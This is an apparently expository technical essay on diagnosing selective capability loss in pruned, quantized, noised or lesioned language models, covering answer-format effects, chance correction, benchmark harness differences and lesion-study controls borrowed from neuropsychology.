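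Location mattered less when Von Rad and colleagues pruned only one part of Llama at a time. The model kept over 90% of its knowledge score and at most 21% of its reasoning score whether they pruned the first half of the layers, the second half, or only one type of component. But these versions reasoned worse than the version that had lost half its weights, even though they had lost under 10% of theirs, so the experiments probably differed in more than location.

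Three models are too few to say how often concentrated damage changes the order. But if a compressed model departs from the usual order, the evaluator should check whether the compression removed a block of neighbouring layers, because exponents measured under damage spread through the whole model may not apply in that case.

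## Changing the answer format or the scoring rule

Evaluators can use fragility exponents to estimate how far the score on a probe should fall, but every probe tests both a subject and a way of answering. A compressed model that fails a chemistry probe may have trouble with chemistry, or only with the answer format. An evaluator can investigate by asking the same questions in several formats or by marking the same answers under several scoring rules.

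### One question in four formats

Wang and Bagci put every question to their damaged models in four formats. If the answer is "Paris", they work as follows:

- *Choosing.* The model writes nothing. A program adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of each candidate answer, and counts the candidate with the highest total as the model's choice. Researchers call this likelihood scoring.
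- *Bare answer.* The model writes "Paris".
- *JSON*, a format that programs use to exchange data. The model writes {"answer": "Paris"}.
- *Twice.* The model writes "Paris, Paris".

An answer in one of the last two formats counted as correct only if both the template and the content were right.

Under random damage, the exponent for bare answers was typically 1.5 times the exponent for choosing, compared with 2.5 times for JSON and 8 times for answers written twice. The ratios under compression were a little smaller, at 1.4, 2.1 and 6.5. If a damaged model keeps 90% of its chance-corrected score when choosing, it should keep only 0.9^8, or 43%, when it has to write each answer twice. Someone who compared a multiple-choice history probe with a chemistry probe that required answers written twice would see what looks like a large selective failure in chemistry, even if the damage had affected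 both subjects equally.

The answer format mattered at least as much as the subject. Averaged over all levels of damage, models kept 42 percentage points more of their ability when choosing than when answering twice. The gap in retained ability between the quarter of tasks with the largest answer margins and the quarter with the smallest was 33 points.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Wang and Bagci rescored the same responses, accepting the correct answer anywhere in the text, to find out how much of this came from the templates. For both scoring rules, the table shows the exponents relative to choosing and the score each exponent implies for a model that keeps 90% when choosing.

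| Format | Exponent, strict marking | Score kept | Exponent, content only | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 1.5 | 85% | 1.45 | 86% |
| JSON | 2.5 | 77% | 1.64 | 84% |
| Twice | 8 | 43% | 1.93 | 82% |

Most of the extra fragility of JSON and repeated answers came from the template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors on repeated answers broke the template, compared with 0.2% of the errors on bare answers. Of these template failures on repeated answers, 79% still contained the right answer, so about two thirds of all the errors on repeated answers were correct answers in the wrong form. When a model got a question wrong in the repeated format, it got the same question right in the bare format 69% of the time. When it got a question wrong in the bare format, it got it right in the repeated format only 1–4% of the time.

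Function calling showed the same problem. In four models, 68.4% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77.4% of those format failures had the right function and arguments.

The lenient rule favors written answers, since it would accept "Paris or Rome", yet bare answers still failed sooner than choices in every model. But this result depends on how often a damaged model's guesses are right. In nine of the 16 tasks, the bare answer was just an option letter, "yes" or "no", and Wang and Bagci assumed that a model guessing in writing would be right as often as one guessing among candidates. A badly damaged model may write no letter at all, which puts its guessing rate closer to zero. If accuracy on a four-option question falls from 80% to 40%, the model has kept 27% of its score above guessing if the guessing rate is 25%, and 50% if the rate is zero. When Wang and Bagci set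 the rate to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust than bare answers in only five of the eight models, and they had predicted at least seven. The finding that templates fail first is much more secure.

It is also unclear why answers written twice are more fragile than JSON, which has more fixed tokens to get right and so should break sooner. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations based on the undamaged model's confidence in what it had to write, and none accounted for the difference.

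Wang and Bagci suspect that having to write the result twice interferes with working out the answer. In an early trial, an undamaged Mistral model gave the right result for only 25% of simple sums in this format. But that trial probably used an instruction that they later reworded, because models took "write the number twice" as telling them to copy numbers from the sum. The low score may therefore be due more to the instruction than to the format.

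### Task demands

Writing an answer can be harder for a language model than choosing it from a list, even though both depend on the same probabilities. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, point out that a model can choose the right answer if it is more probable than the few alternatives offered. For the model to write that answer, it has to be more probable than everything else the model might write.

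The idea of a *task demand* comes from developmental psychology. It means something that makes a test difficult for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared written answers with likelihood scoring. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked which one it found more probable. They tested word prediction with and without an explicit question. The less demanding method usually gave better results, and its advantage tended to be larger in smaller models. This relation with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas. They also tested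 one model at ten points during its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

Guessing could produce part of this pattern. Hu and Frank measured the gap between methods in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, without correcting for chance. A model that knows nothing would get 50% when choosing between two answers and perhaps 1% when writing its own, a gap of 4.6. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest would get 75% and 50%, a gap of 1.1. The gap shrinks as knowledge grows, even though writing is no harder for the first model than for the second. The smallest model's gap on the trick questions was infinite.

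Guessing doesn't affect the word prediction results, because Hu and Frank compared the log-probability of the same word under both methods. The gap still shrank as models got larger, so I don't think guessing explains the whole effect.

Choosing an answer is not always easier for models than producing one. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers, possibly because the wrong options were deliberately confusing.

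### The same questions before and after pruning

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it on 200 questions in each of several languages. They looked only at questions that the original model had got right both in writing and by choosing from four options. After pruning, the model could still choose the answer but no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 34% in Russian, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

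Guessing alone cannot explain the higher figures. A model that no longer knew any of the answers would still guess correctly about a quarter of the time, so guessing could account for at most about 25% of the questions in this group.

However, the model may have rejected implausible options without knowing the answer. Before pruning, it chose the correct answer 90.0% of the time but wrote it only 46.9% of the time, so it could already pick out many answers it couldn't produce. Wen and colleagues tried to make choosing harder by using the wrong options closest in spelling to the right one. Across all languages, the share of questions the pruned model could answer only by choosing barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%. The new options prevent some easy eliminations, but options with similar spelling may still differ in plausibility.

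They also checked whether a list of options helps just by showing what kind of answer to give. The original model's written accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with a list of wrong options and 32.1% with a list of unrelated ones. It rose to 75.8% only when the list included the right answer.

After correction for the different baselines, pruning lowered the model's score by 21% when it wrote answers unaided, 10% when it wrote them with the options in view and 5% when it chose among the options. Measured by exponents, unaided writing was more than four times as fragile as choosing, and writing with the options in view was only about twice as fragile. The first ratio is much larger than Wang and Bagci's 1.5, possibly in part because many of their bare answers were letters that the model copied from a list.

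Some of the failures may come from how the answers were scored. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues treat the second answer as incorrect, although 1427 is in the 15th century. Pruning made this answer vaguer, which is a real loss, but did not make it false. It would be useful to know how many of the other failures were of this kind.

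### Likelihood scoring after random noise

An experiment by Badkur and Dak produced an even larger gap. They added random noise to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at first, noise in different parts of the model seemed to damage different capabilities. They then tested the same capability in two ways and found that much of the contrast came from the scoring. With heavy noise in the attention weights of layer 29, which help the model combine information from different tokens, the model retained 47.4% on MMLU under likelihood scoring but only 4.4% when it had to write its answers. The scoring program could not extract an answer from 93.1% of the written responses.

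Only 6.9% of the responses were readable. If 4.4% is the accuracy over all questions, about 64% of the readable answers were right, far more than guessing would give. The readable answers may have been to easier questions, so this rate may not hold for the rest. But the low score is due more to unusable text than to wrong choices.

The amount of knowledge that survived is less certain, because the 47.4% in Badkur and Dak's summary could be either an accuracy or a share of the original score. Suppose the undamaged model scores about 68%. If 47.4% is an accuracy, the damaged model kept 52% of the original score after correction for guessing. If 47.4% is the share of the raw score that it kept, its accuracy is about 32%, and it kept only 17% of the original score after the same correction.

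Badkur and Dak conclude that likelihood scoring cannot show that a modified model still generates usable answers. Failing to generate them is equally poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

Some differences between capabilities remain even when both tasks require written answers. With milder noise, the same model kept 82.2% of its performance on instruction following but only 45.1% on GSM8K word problems.

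### An audit of 20 published studies

Many claims about which abilities fail first are based on comparisons between tasks that use different formats. Wang and Bagci re-examined 20 studies of models under pruning, quantization, hardware faults, longer prompts and other strains. They could recompute 13 rankings of tasks by fragility. In nine of these, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format.

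One of the reversals comes from a study by Du and colleagues, who gave Mistral-7B longer prompts. It lost 34.2 points on GSM8K and 20.3 points on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, so arithmetic looked more fragile than knowledge. The correction works like this:

1. Guessing earns almost nothing on GSM8K. Wang and Bagci put the corrected loss at 48%, which implies that the model started at about 71% and fell to about 37%.
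2. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU. The corrected loss is 70%, which implies that the model started at about 54% and fell to about 34%.
3. The model therefore had only 29 points to lose on MMLU before it reached the level of guessing, and it lost 20 of them. On GSM8K it lost 34 points out of 71.

MMLU had a larger relative loss than GSM8K, although its raw loss was smaller. But this is a poor comparison of knowledge with arithmetic, because the GSM8K prompts included worked solutions. The model could find the answer in the prompt instead of calculating it.

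Correct guesses can also make a capability appear to recover. Another study compressed a model with 30 billion weights to two bits per weight. The model scored 3.7% on MMLU without examples and 26.1% with five examples in the prompt, which is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The examples may have taught the model to answer with a letter, but the result is not evidence that they recovered any knowledge.

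Some rankings survived. Gromov and colleagues removed 20% of a model's layers, and its GSM8K score fell from 50.0% to 10.6% while its MMLU score held up. It held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning on MMLU, so the need to generate text cannot explain the difference. In a study of quantization by Liu and colleagues, harder mathematics failed before easier mathematics in the same format. Li and colleagues stored weights in three bits, and their models still lost more on GSM8K than on MMLU after correction, although the gap was small in two of the three sizes:

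| Model size | Corrected loss on GSM8K | Corrected loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 42% | 38% |
| 13 billion weights | 34% | 17% |
| 70 billion weights | 14% | 10% |

Difficult mathematics therefore seems more fragile in several settings, but long answers are not always the cause. In another study, models affected by hardware faults did better on the same questions when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly.

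Wang and Bagci read some of these values off graphs, with errors of up to three points. They were also checking studies that seemed to conflict with their own theory, so an independent audit would be useful. But the correction for chance is simple arithmetic, and the reason for making it does not depend on their theory.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

Similar choices affect the scores of the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out by playing. A *harness* is the software that passes each situation to the model and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

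According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

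Most of Astra's shortfall in the Standard result looks like an access failure, although that result alone might suggest that Astra could not work out many of the games. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the Provider Adapter supplied the rules. It let the model keep what it had already worked out. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 caused a similar failure by discarding the model's earlier reasoning at every turn.

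OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Sol solved all six levels in a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the company's explanation.

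The Provider Adapter is more useful for finding out what Astra can do, and the Standard harness is more useful for comparing it with models that ran under the same conditions. A widely repeated comparison, which TNW also made, set Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both, where Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

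### Every task in every format

The best protection against these mistakes is a *crossed design*, in which an evaluator tests every task in every format. Wang and Bagci used this design. If a format makes all tasks more fragile by the same factor, each probe's exponent should equal one number for the task multiplied by one number for the format. This rule explained a median of 89% of the variance in the logarithms of the exponents. When they estimated the numbers from three kinds of random damage, the predicted exponents for the fourth kind correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.60 using only the task numbers and 0.51 using only the format numbers.

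The rule helps an evaluator locate a problem. Suppose a damaged model keeps 90% of its history score when choosing from listed options and 85% when writing bare answers. If chemistry is normally three times as fragile, the model should keep about 73% of its chemistry score when choosing and 62% when writing. If it keeps 73% when choosing but only 20% when writing, the unexpected loss occurs only in written chemistry answers. The model may be refusing to name dangerous compounds, or the marking program may be rejecting alternative names. If it keeps 20% when choosing and 9% when writing, the usual relation between the formats still holds, and the problem lies in something both formats need.

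A model that does well when choosing an answer but poorly when writing one may know the answer securely but be unable to express it, or may know it only well enough to pick it out from a few alternatives. Multiple-choice results can't distinguish these explanations because the correct answer is already among the options.

A crossed design also needs a scale on which to compare changes. If OpenAI's tripling applied to Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Sol would score about 23% in the more helpful harness. Astra's gain would be larger in points (37, versus 16 for Sol), but Sol's would be larger as a ratio (a factor of 3, versus 1.6 for Astra). For compression, Wang and Bagci's exponents provide a scale that fits the data reasonably well, but nobody has shown that a similar rule holds for harnesses.

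The design provides the least information about the cause when the model fails a task in every format. Randomly damaging copies of the reference model can show whether its chemistry ability was already fragile. If it was not, the model may have lost that ability specifically, or it may still have the ability but be unable to access it because of a failure that takes effect before it begins to form an answer. A fifth format would not separate these two explanations if it depended on the same blocked step.

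## Disabling chosen parts of a model

When a model fails questions on one subject in every answer format, its scores may not show what went wrong inside it. Researchers can study this problem by causing a failure themselves. They create a *lesion* by disabling chosen weights, units or attention heads in a working model, then check whether they can identify the disabled part from the test results.

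Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Each layer has two main components. *Attention* moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each token separately. Attention has several *heads* that work in parallel, and each can draw on different tokens.

### Artificial aphasias

Aphasia is a loss of language abilities after brain damage, and its symptoms vary with the injury. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested whether the symptoms of damaged language models also depend on where the damage is. They used five models with about 1 billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set a percentage of the weights in one matrix in one layer to zero. They tested seven types of matrix, four in attention and three in the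 feed-forward network, and five percentages from 0% to 100%.

The damaged models produced 112,426 outputs in response to 20 prompts, including requests to repeat a word or describe a happy childhood memory. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, invented words and endless repetition.

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions. The mix of symptoms also differed. Feed-forward lesions led to more vague content, stock phrases and drifting off topic. Roll and colleagues measured the size of this difference as

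d = √Σ(f − a)²

where f and a are the rates of one symptom after feed-forward and attention lesions, and the sum covers all 21 symptoms. The result was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.45 to 5.66. Raising the severity of a lesion by one step, for example from 50% to 75%, changed the mix by about as much. When Roll and colleagues counted only completely disabled matrices, the difference was 8.05 points.

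The difference is probably real. Of the 35 ways to divide the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, the division into feed-forward and attention matrices gave the largest value of d. But the difference is almost useless for diagnosis. When a classifier tried to identify the damaged component from the symptoms of a single lesion in a model it had not seen before, it was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

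Many of the symptoms did not come from the lesions. On open-ended prompts, the average rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers was 33.4% in damaged models and 32.3% in intact ones. Small models often ramble, and lesions in the last third of the layers had almost no effect. An evaluator without an intact model for comparison could easily mistake this behavior for a sign of damage.

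Roll and colleagues compared lesions of equal severity in the same layer of the same model, but equal severity means an equal share of a matrix, and feed-forward matrices are much larger than attention matrices. In the first 13 layers of the Gemma model, the feed-forward "gate" matrices have 103.5 million weights and the attention "key" matrices have 3.8 million, so a lesion of the same severity removes 27 times as many weights from the gates. They therefore also compared lesions that left outputs of similar length, which gave a difference of 3.25 points, and lesions that caused a similar number of symptoms, which gave a difference of 4.60 points. These results show that the amount of visible damage doesn't explain the difference in the mix of symptoms.

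It is less clear which symptoms go with which component. A second model, Gemma 4, scored a subset of the outputs, and its scores differed between key and feed-forward lesions by about as much as Gemini's. But the direction of the difference only partly matched, and some symptoms linked to feed-forward lesions in Gemini's scores were more common after attention lesions in Gemma's.

The language models' symptoms also rarely formed the clusters that help doctors recognise a type of aphasia. In a sample of texts that human experts had marked, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, compared with three in the models.

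Larger models were harder to damage. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, disabling a matrix in one layer caused no detectable symptoms. The contrast between components reappeared only when weights were disabled across several layers. With 25% of the gate weights set to zero, the model got stuck repeating itself in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for the same share of key weights. However, the gates are again much larger than the keys, so the same share means more disabled weights. These tests were also too limited to show whether the full pattern holds in larger models.

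### Five attention heads and mathematics

Disabling individual attention heads can produce a much clearer selective failure. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so finding the most important five by testing every head in each of five rounds takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found a faster way:

1. Disable a random 2% of the heads and measure the model's accuracy on 100 mathematical word problems.
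2. Repeat this with about 100 different random sets of heads.
3. Fit a regression that estimates each head's effect on accuracy, on the assumption that only a few heads matter and that their effects add up.
4. Disable the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects, then run the full benchmarks.

In six models from the Llama and Qwen families, disabling the five heads lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 22.8 to 60.5 percentage points. The average score on four general benchmarks, which cover common sense, reading and school knowledge, fell by at most 1.3 points.

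For Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues also disabled five heads at random:

| Heads disabled | Fall on GSM8K | Average fall on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 40.6 points | 1.0 points |
| Five random heads | 6.0 points | 1.1 points |

The random lesions lowered scores on the general benchmarks as much as the chosen ones did, but they lowered mathematics scores much less. If more random damage had lowered both in the same ratio until GSM8K had fallen by 40.6 points, the general benchmarks would have fallen by about seven points instead of one. This estimate is rough because the effect of random lesions on GSM8K varied widely. Even so, general degradation is a poor explanation for the large drop in mathematics.

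The answer format does not explain the drop in accuracy either. Disabling the heads that Bair and colleagues found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on simple arithmetic by 60.2 points. GSM8K requires the model to write its answers, while the arithmetic test compares the probabilities the model assigns to given answers.

Other abilities were less concentrated in a few heads. Disabling the five most important heads for programming in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its programming score by only 11.7 points. For questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, no small set of heads in that model produced a large drop when disabled.

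Bair and colleagues suggest that abilities are more concentrated in larger models, but their results are mixed. Disabling five heads lowered the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's GSM8K score by 60.5 points and the 14-billion-weight version's by only 23.3.

### Misleading results from a single head

Bair and colleagues also found heads whose loss damages many abilities at once, and they excluded these from the lists of specialised heads. Part of the selectivity in their results therefore comes from this filtering.

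Disabling one such head in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the mathematics score by 81 points, programming by 63 and the general benchmarks by 38, while the average score for rhyming and swearing rose slightly. The transcripts show a much more general breakdown than a loss of reasoning. In mathematics the model often repeated one sentence, and for programming problems it kept writing a function that checks whether a number is prime, regardless of the problem. Someone who tested only mathematics, programming and rhyming might miss this and conclude that the model had lost its ability to reason but kept its feel for language.

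In the two smallest Llama models, disabling a single head reduced scores on MMLU and on the hazardous-knowledge questions to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on the other benchmarks, including the science questions of ARC-Challenge, barely changed. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles a particular question format. This is plausible, because common testing software has models choose an option letter on MMLU but compares the full text of the answers on ARC-Challenge. The head may help the model connect an answer to its letter, in which case the lower scores would not show a loss of knowledge.

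### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists locate the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the same method on language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and recorded the activity of every unit in the output of each layer. They then ranked the units by how reliably each one responded more strongly to sentences than to non-words.

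In ten models, they disabled between 0.125% and 1% of the units, starting with the most language-selective. As a control, they disabled the same number of units chosen at random from the rest. Disabling even the top 0.125% clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks. The effect size (the difference in average scores divided by their standard deviation) was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the random units.

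The intact Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It did the same with 1% of its units disabled at random, but with 1% of its language-selective units disabled, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

The choice of units clearly matters, but these results do not show a selective loss of language. A model that writes "foxfool" would fail almost any written test, including arithmetic. In people, by contrast, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic largely intact. A stricter control would disable random units as active as the chosen ones, since disabling a very active unit may disrupt the model regardless of the unit's function.

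Among the language tasks, the lesions also greatly reduced performance on judgements of grammar and sentiment, but had a much smaller effect on two tests of inference. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that performance on the inference tests relies on other units. Chance-corrected scores would help to check this explanation.

A repeat of the search for units specialised in demanding reasoning found good evidence of them in only three of the ten models. For units specialised in social reasoning, there was good evidence in four. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a part found in one model has a counterpart in another.

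### Controls for general damage

A random lesion of equal size shows whether disabling that many units or weights is harmful regardless of where they are in the model. It does not show that a targeted lesion is specific to one capability, because lesions of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. When Roll and colleagues disabled all the attention key matrices in the first 13 layers of Gemma, its responses shrank to about a tenth of their normal length. Setting the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero did not change the length. This shows that the key matrices are important, but they could be important for everything the model does.

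A *dose-response curve*, which records scores on two tasks as the researcher gradually enlarges the lesion, provides more information. Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues did this in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2025), using a 72-billion-weight model that accepts images and text. They found units that responded more to written words than to faces, objects or scrambled words. They then disabled more and more of these units until the model's accuracy at telling real words from invented ones fell below 65%, which happened at 6.89% of the units.

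At that point the model still did well on visual puzzles, and only larger lesions lowered its score on them. Random lesions of equal size affected reading and visual puzzles about equally, so the targeted lesions did not impair reading first simply because reading is more fragile. The visual test had only 12 puzzles, each worth more than eight percentage points, so a modest decline could easily go unnoticed.

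The most direct control compares the targeted lesion with a random lesion that raises overall *language-modelling loss* by the same amount. This loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The researcher enlarges the random lesion until the losses match, then compares the two models on every probe. If the targeted lesion lowers the chemistry score by 40 points and the matched random lesion lowers it by 12, general degradation would account for about 12 of the 40 points.

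Roll and colleagues came close to this by pairing lesions that had similar effects on the model's next-token probabilities and final internal state. Across 96 pairs, the median difference in symptoms between feed-forward and attention lesions was 27.2 points. This isn't directly comparable to the earlier 3.73, because it comes from individual lesions instead of averages and so includes much more noise. In a smaller check with ten symptoms, choosing different random weights for the same kind of lesion changed the mix of symptoms by 13.5 points on average, while changing the component changed it by 17.3. To interpret the 27.2 points, one would need to know how much two attention lesions differ when matched in the same way.

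In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six models to predict the brain activity of 112 people as they listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. When they disabled a "core" of weights, 1% of the total, that seemed important for all three languages, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. They took this as evidence that the core carries features of language that the brain also uses.

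But the core lesion nearly destroyed one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. Its *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Assigning equal probability to every token in Qwen's vocabulary would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, roughly 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text much worse than uniform guessing would.

Cui and colleagues admit that the lesion may have corrupted the model's representations as a whole. They offer two reasons to think it did more than that. Random lesions did less harm, and the predictions worsened most in the language areas of the brain. The second reason is weak, because the intact models predicted those areas best, so their predictions had the most room to worsen there. Cui and colleagues concede that neither reason is conclusive and recommend dose-response and matched-performance controls.

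Their lesions to weights that mattered mainly for one language are better evidence. These lesions did much less overall damage and worsened predictions most for speakers of the matching language. This cross-over is hard to explain by the decline of a single resource. The separation was incomplete, since English and French lesions each affected predictions for speakers of both languages.

### Small edits across the whole model

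Disabling heads or units works best if an ability depends on a few identifiable parts. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead looked for a small change, spread over all the layers, that removes one ability. They left the original weights alone and added a change to each matrix:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

A and B are narrow matrices, α is a constant, and r, the *rank*, is the number of independent directions in which the change can push the layer's output. Fu and colleagues mostly used a rank of 2. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, A and B together contain 8,192 numbers, compared with 4.2 million in the original matrix.

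They trained these numbers to make the model give right and wrong answers equal probabilities on one task, while penalising any effect on ordinary text. One of the tasks was to work out who receives something, as in completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On this task, the edit lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-weight Llama model by 43 percentage points. Perplexity rose only from 11.1 to 11.2, and the average score on 24 other tasks fell from 50% to 49%.

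Fu and colleagues compared this with eight methods for finding important components, adding noise to the ten components that each method ranked highest. Adding noise to the components chosen by causal tracing lowered accuracy on the same task by 38 points, but it also raised perplexity to 104 and reduced the average score on the other tasks to 4%.

The experiment shows that a selective failure need not come from damage to a distinct part of the model. It does not rule out that abilities have locations, because of the methods compared, Fu and colleagues trained only their own to protect the rest of the model. Some differences between methods are also tiny. Each test set had only 20 to 40 questions, so SCALPEL's two-point lead over the next-best method on translation amounts to less than one question.

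They also found that edits of higher rank often removed abilities less effectively, and took this as evidence that each ability occupies only a few dimensions. This doesn't follow, because an edit of rank 8 can make every change that an edit of rank 2 can, so a weaker result must come from the training. They do acknowledge that the edit they found may not be the only one or the smallest possible.

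The knowledge may also have survived. Fu and colleagues trained the model to stop preferring the right answer, which it could do by cancelling the influence of knowledge it still has. That would be an access failure, even though the scores fell for one ability and barely changed for the others, as they would in a specific loss.

### From a lesion to a natural failure

The same uncertainty applies to the five mathematics heads. The lay summary of *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* states that five heads can be "responsible for a model's ability to do math". The paper makes the weaker claim that the heads are necessary but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the specialised heads and disabled most of the others, the model did poorly.

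Disabling just two of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B caused most of the loss on GSM8K. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. If these heads fetch the numbers, disabling them may leave the calculation intact but without its inputs. Restoring the missing activity could help test this.

Lesions also put a model into states that never occurred in training, so a failure may reflect the model's response to an unnatural signal. Replacing a head's output with its average value instead of zero is a partial check. When Bair and colleagues did this, the GSM8K score fell by 36.3 points, close to the 40.6-point drop with zero, so the collapse does not depend on using zero.

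Roll and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing weights with the average weight of the matrix. This was a much weaker test, because that average is so close to zero that using it is almost the same as setting the weights to zero. When they used the average of each row or column instead, the contrast between key and feed-forward lesions looked considerably less like the original.

How researchers weaken a part can also affect the result. Honarmand and colleagues tried multiplying the activity of the word-selective units by various factors instead of switching them off. Positive factors had little effect, and negative ones ruined the model's overall output. Only switching the units off completely produced a selective reading problem. A developer's compression method is unlikely to switch off one set of units and leave everything else unchanged.

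Even a perfectly selective lesion shows only that one kind of damage can produce a pattern of failures, not which kind probably caused the failures an evaluator sees. For example, the layer removal by Gromov and colleagues produced a similar pattern without targeting mathematics.

Suppose losing the five heads produces this pattern 90% of the time and ordinary compression produces it 20% of the time. If ordinary compression is 100 times more common than damage concentrated in those heads, the odds are still about 22 to 1 that ordinary compression caused the pattern.

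An evaluator who has the reference model can test the suspicion directly. If the pruned model fails at mathematics because pruning damaged those heads, copying their original weights back into it should restore much of the lost score, and copying back the same number of other heads should not. Disabling the heads in the pruned model is less informative because, if its score is already near zero, it can hardly fall further, whatever caused the failure.

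## Recovering the answer without changing the model

To copy weights back into a damaged model, an evaluator needs the reference model and access to its weights. Someone who can only send prompts can still repeat a failed question, add a hint, reverse the question or let the model reason first. If any of these methods restores the answer without supplying it, the original failure was an access failure.

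### Damaged stores and damaged access

In 1979 the neuropsychologists Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice drew the same distinction between patients. Some people who fail to understand a word have lost what they knew about it, while others still have the knowledge but can't reliably reach it. Their proposal led to a set of signs for telling the two apart:

| | Damaged store | Damaged access |
|---|---|---|
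| Repeated tests | The same items fail each time | Different items fail each time |
| Frequency | Common items survive better | Frequency matters little |
| Cues | Little help | Often restore the answer |
| Pacing | Makes little difference | More time between items helps |

*The semantic storage loss score* describes a test that uses two of these signs. Patients name 64 pictures, and if they can't name the ostrich, for example, the tester says "os". A patient who has lost the concept should still fail to name the picture, and should also fail to match the word "ostrich" to it.

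Patients with semantic dementia mostly fit the first column. The second column fits semantic aphasia better, according to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*. Patients with semantic aphasia have trouble controlling how they use their knowledge, so they may fail an item on one task and pass it on another, and cues help them a lot.

Other patients are harder to classify. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* reports on three patients who consistently failed certain items. They could name other pictures shown for 300 milliseconds but did much worse at 20 milliseconds, which suggests they had an access problem as well as lost knowledge. In *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*, Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) found that repeating related items worsened performance only in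 patients with prefrontal damage, although both groups had trouble with meaning.

Brenda Rapp and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 1993 that all such signs depend on a theory of how the mind stores and retrieves knowledge. They thought the distinction might be useful but found the evidence for it far from compelling. The first sign assumes that a patient who has lost an item will fail on it every time. But if a memory is spread over many connections, damage might only weaken it, so that the patient succeeds on some days and fails on others. The frequency sign has a similar problem. *The contribution of executive control to semantic cognition* suggests that familiar concepts have more associations and therefore need more control, which could hide the usual advantage of familiarity in patients whose control is impaired.

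### Applying the signs to a language model

Sampling settings alone can make a language model look consistent or inconsistent. *Temperature* controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. If two one-token answers have probabilities p and q at temperature 1, their ratio at temperature T is (p/q)^(1/T).

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%. At temperature 1, two tests of the same question give the same result 52% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the model is right 69% of the time and the tests agree 57% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, both figures approach 100%, although the model itself has not changed.

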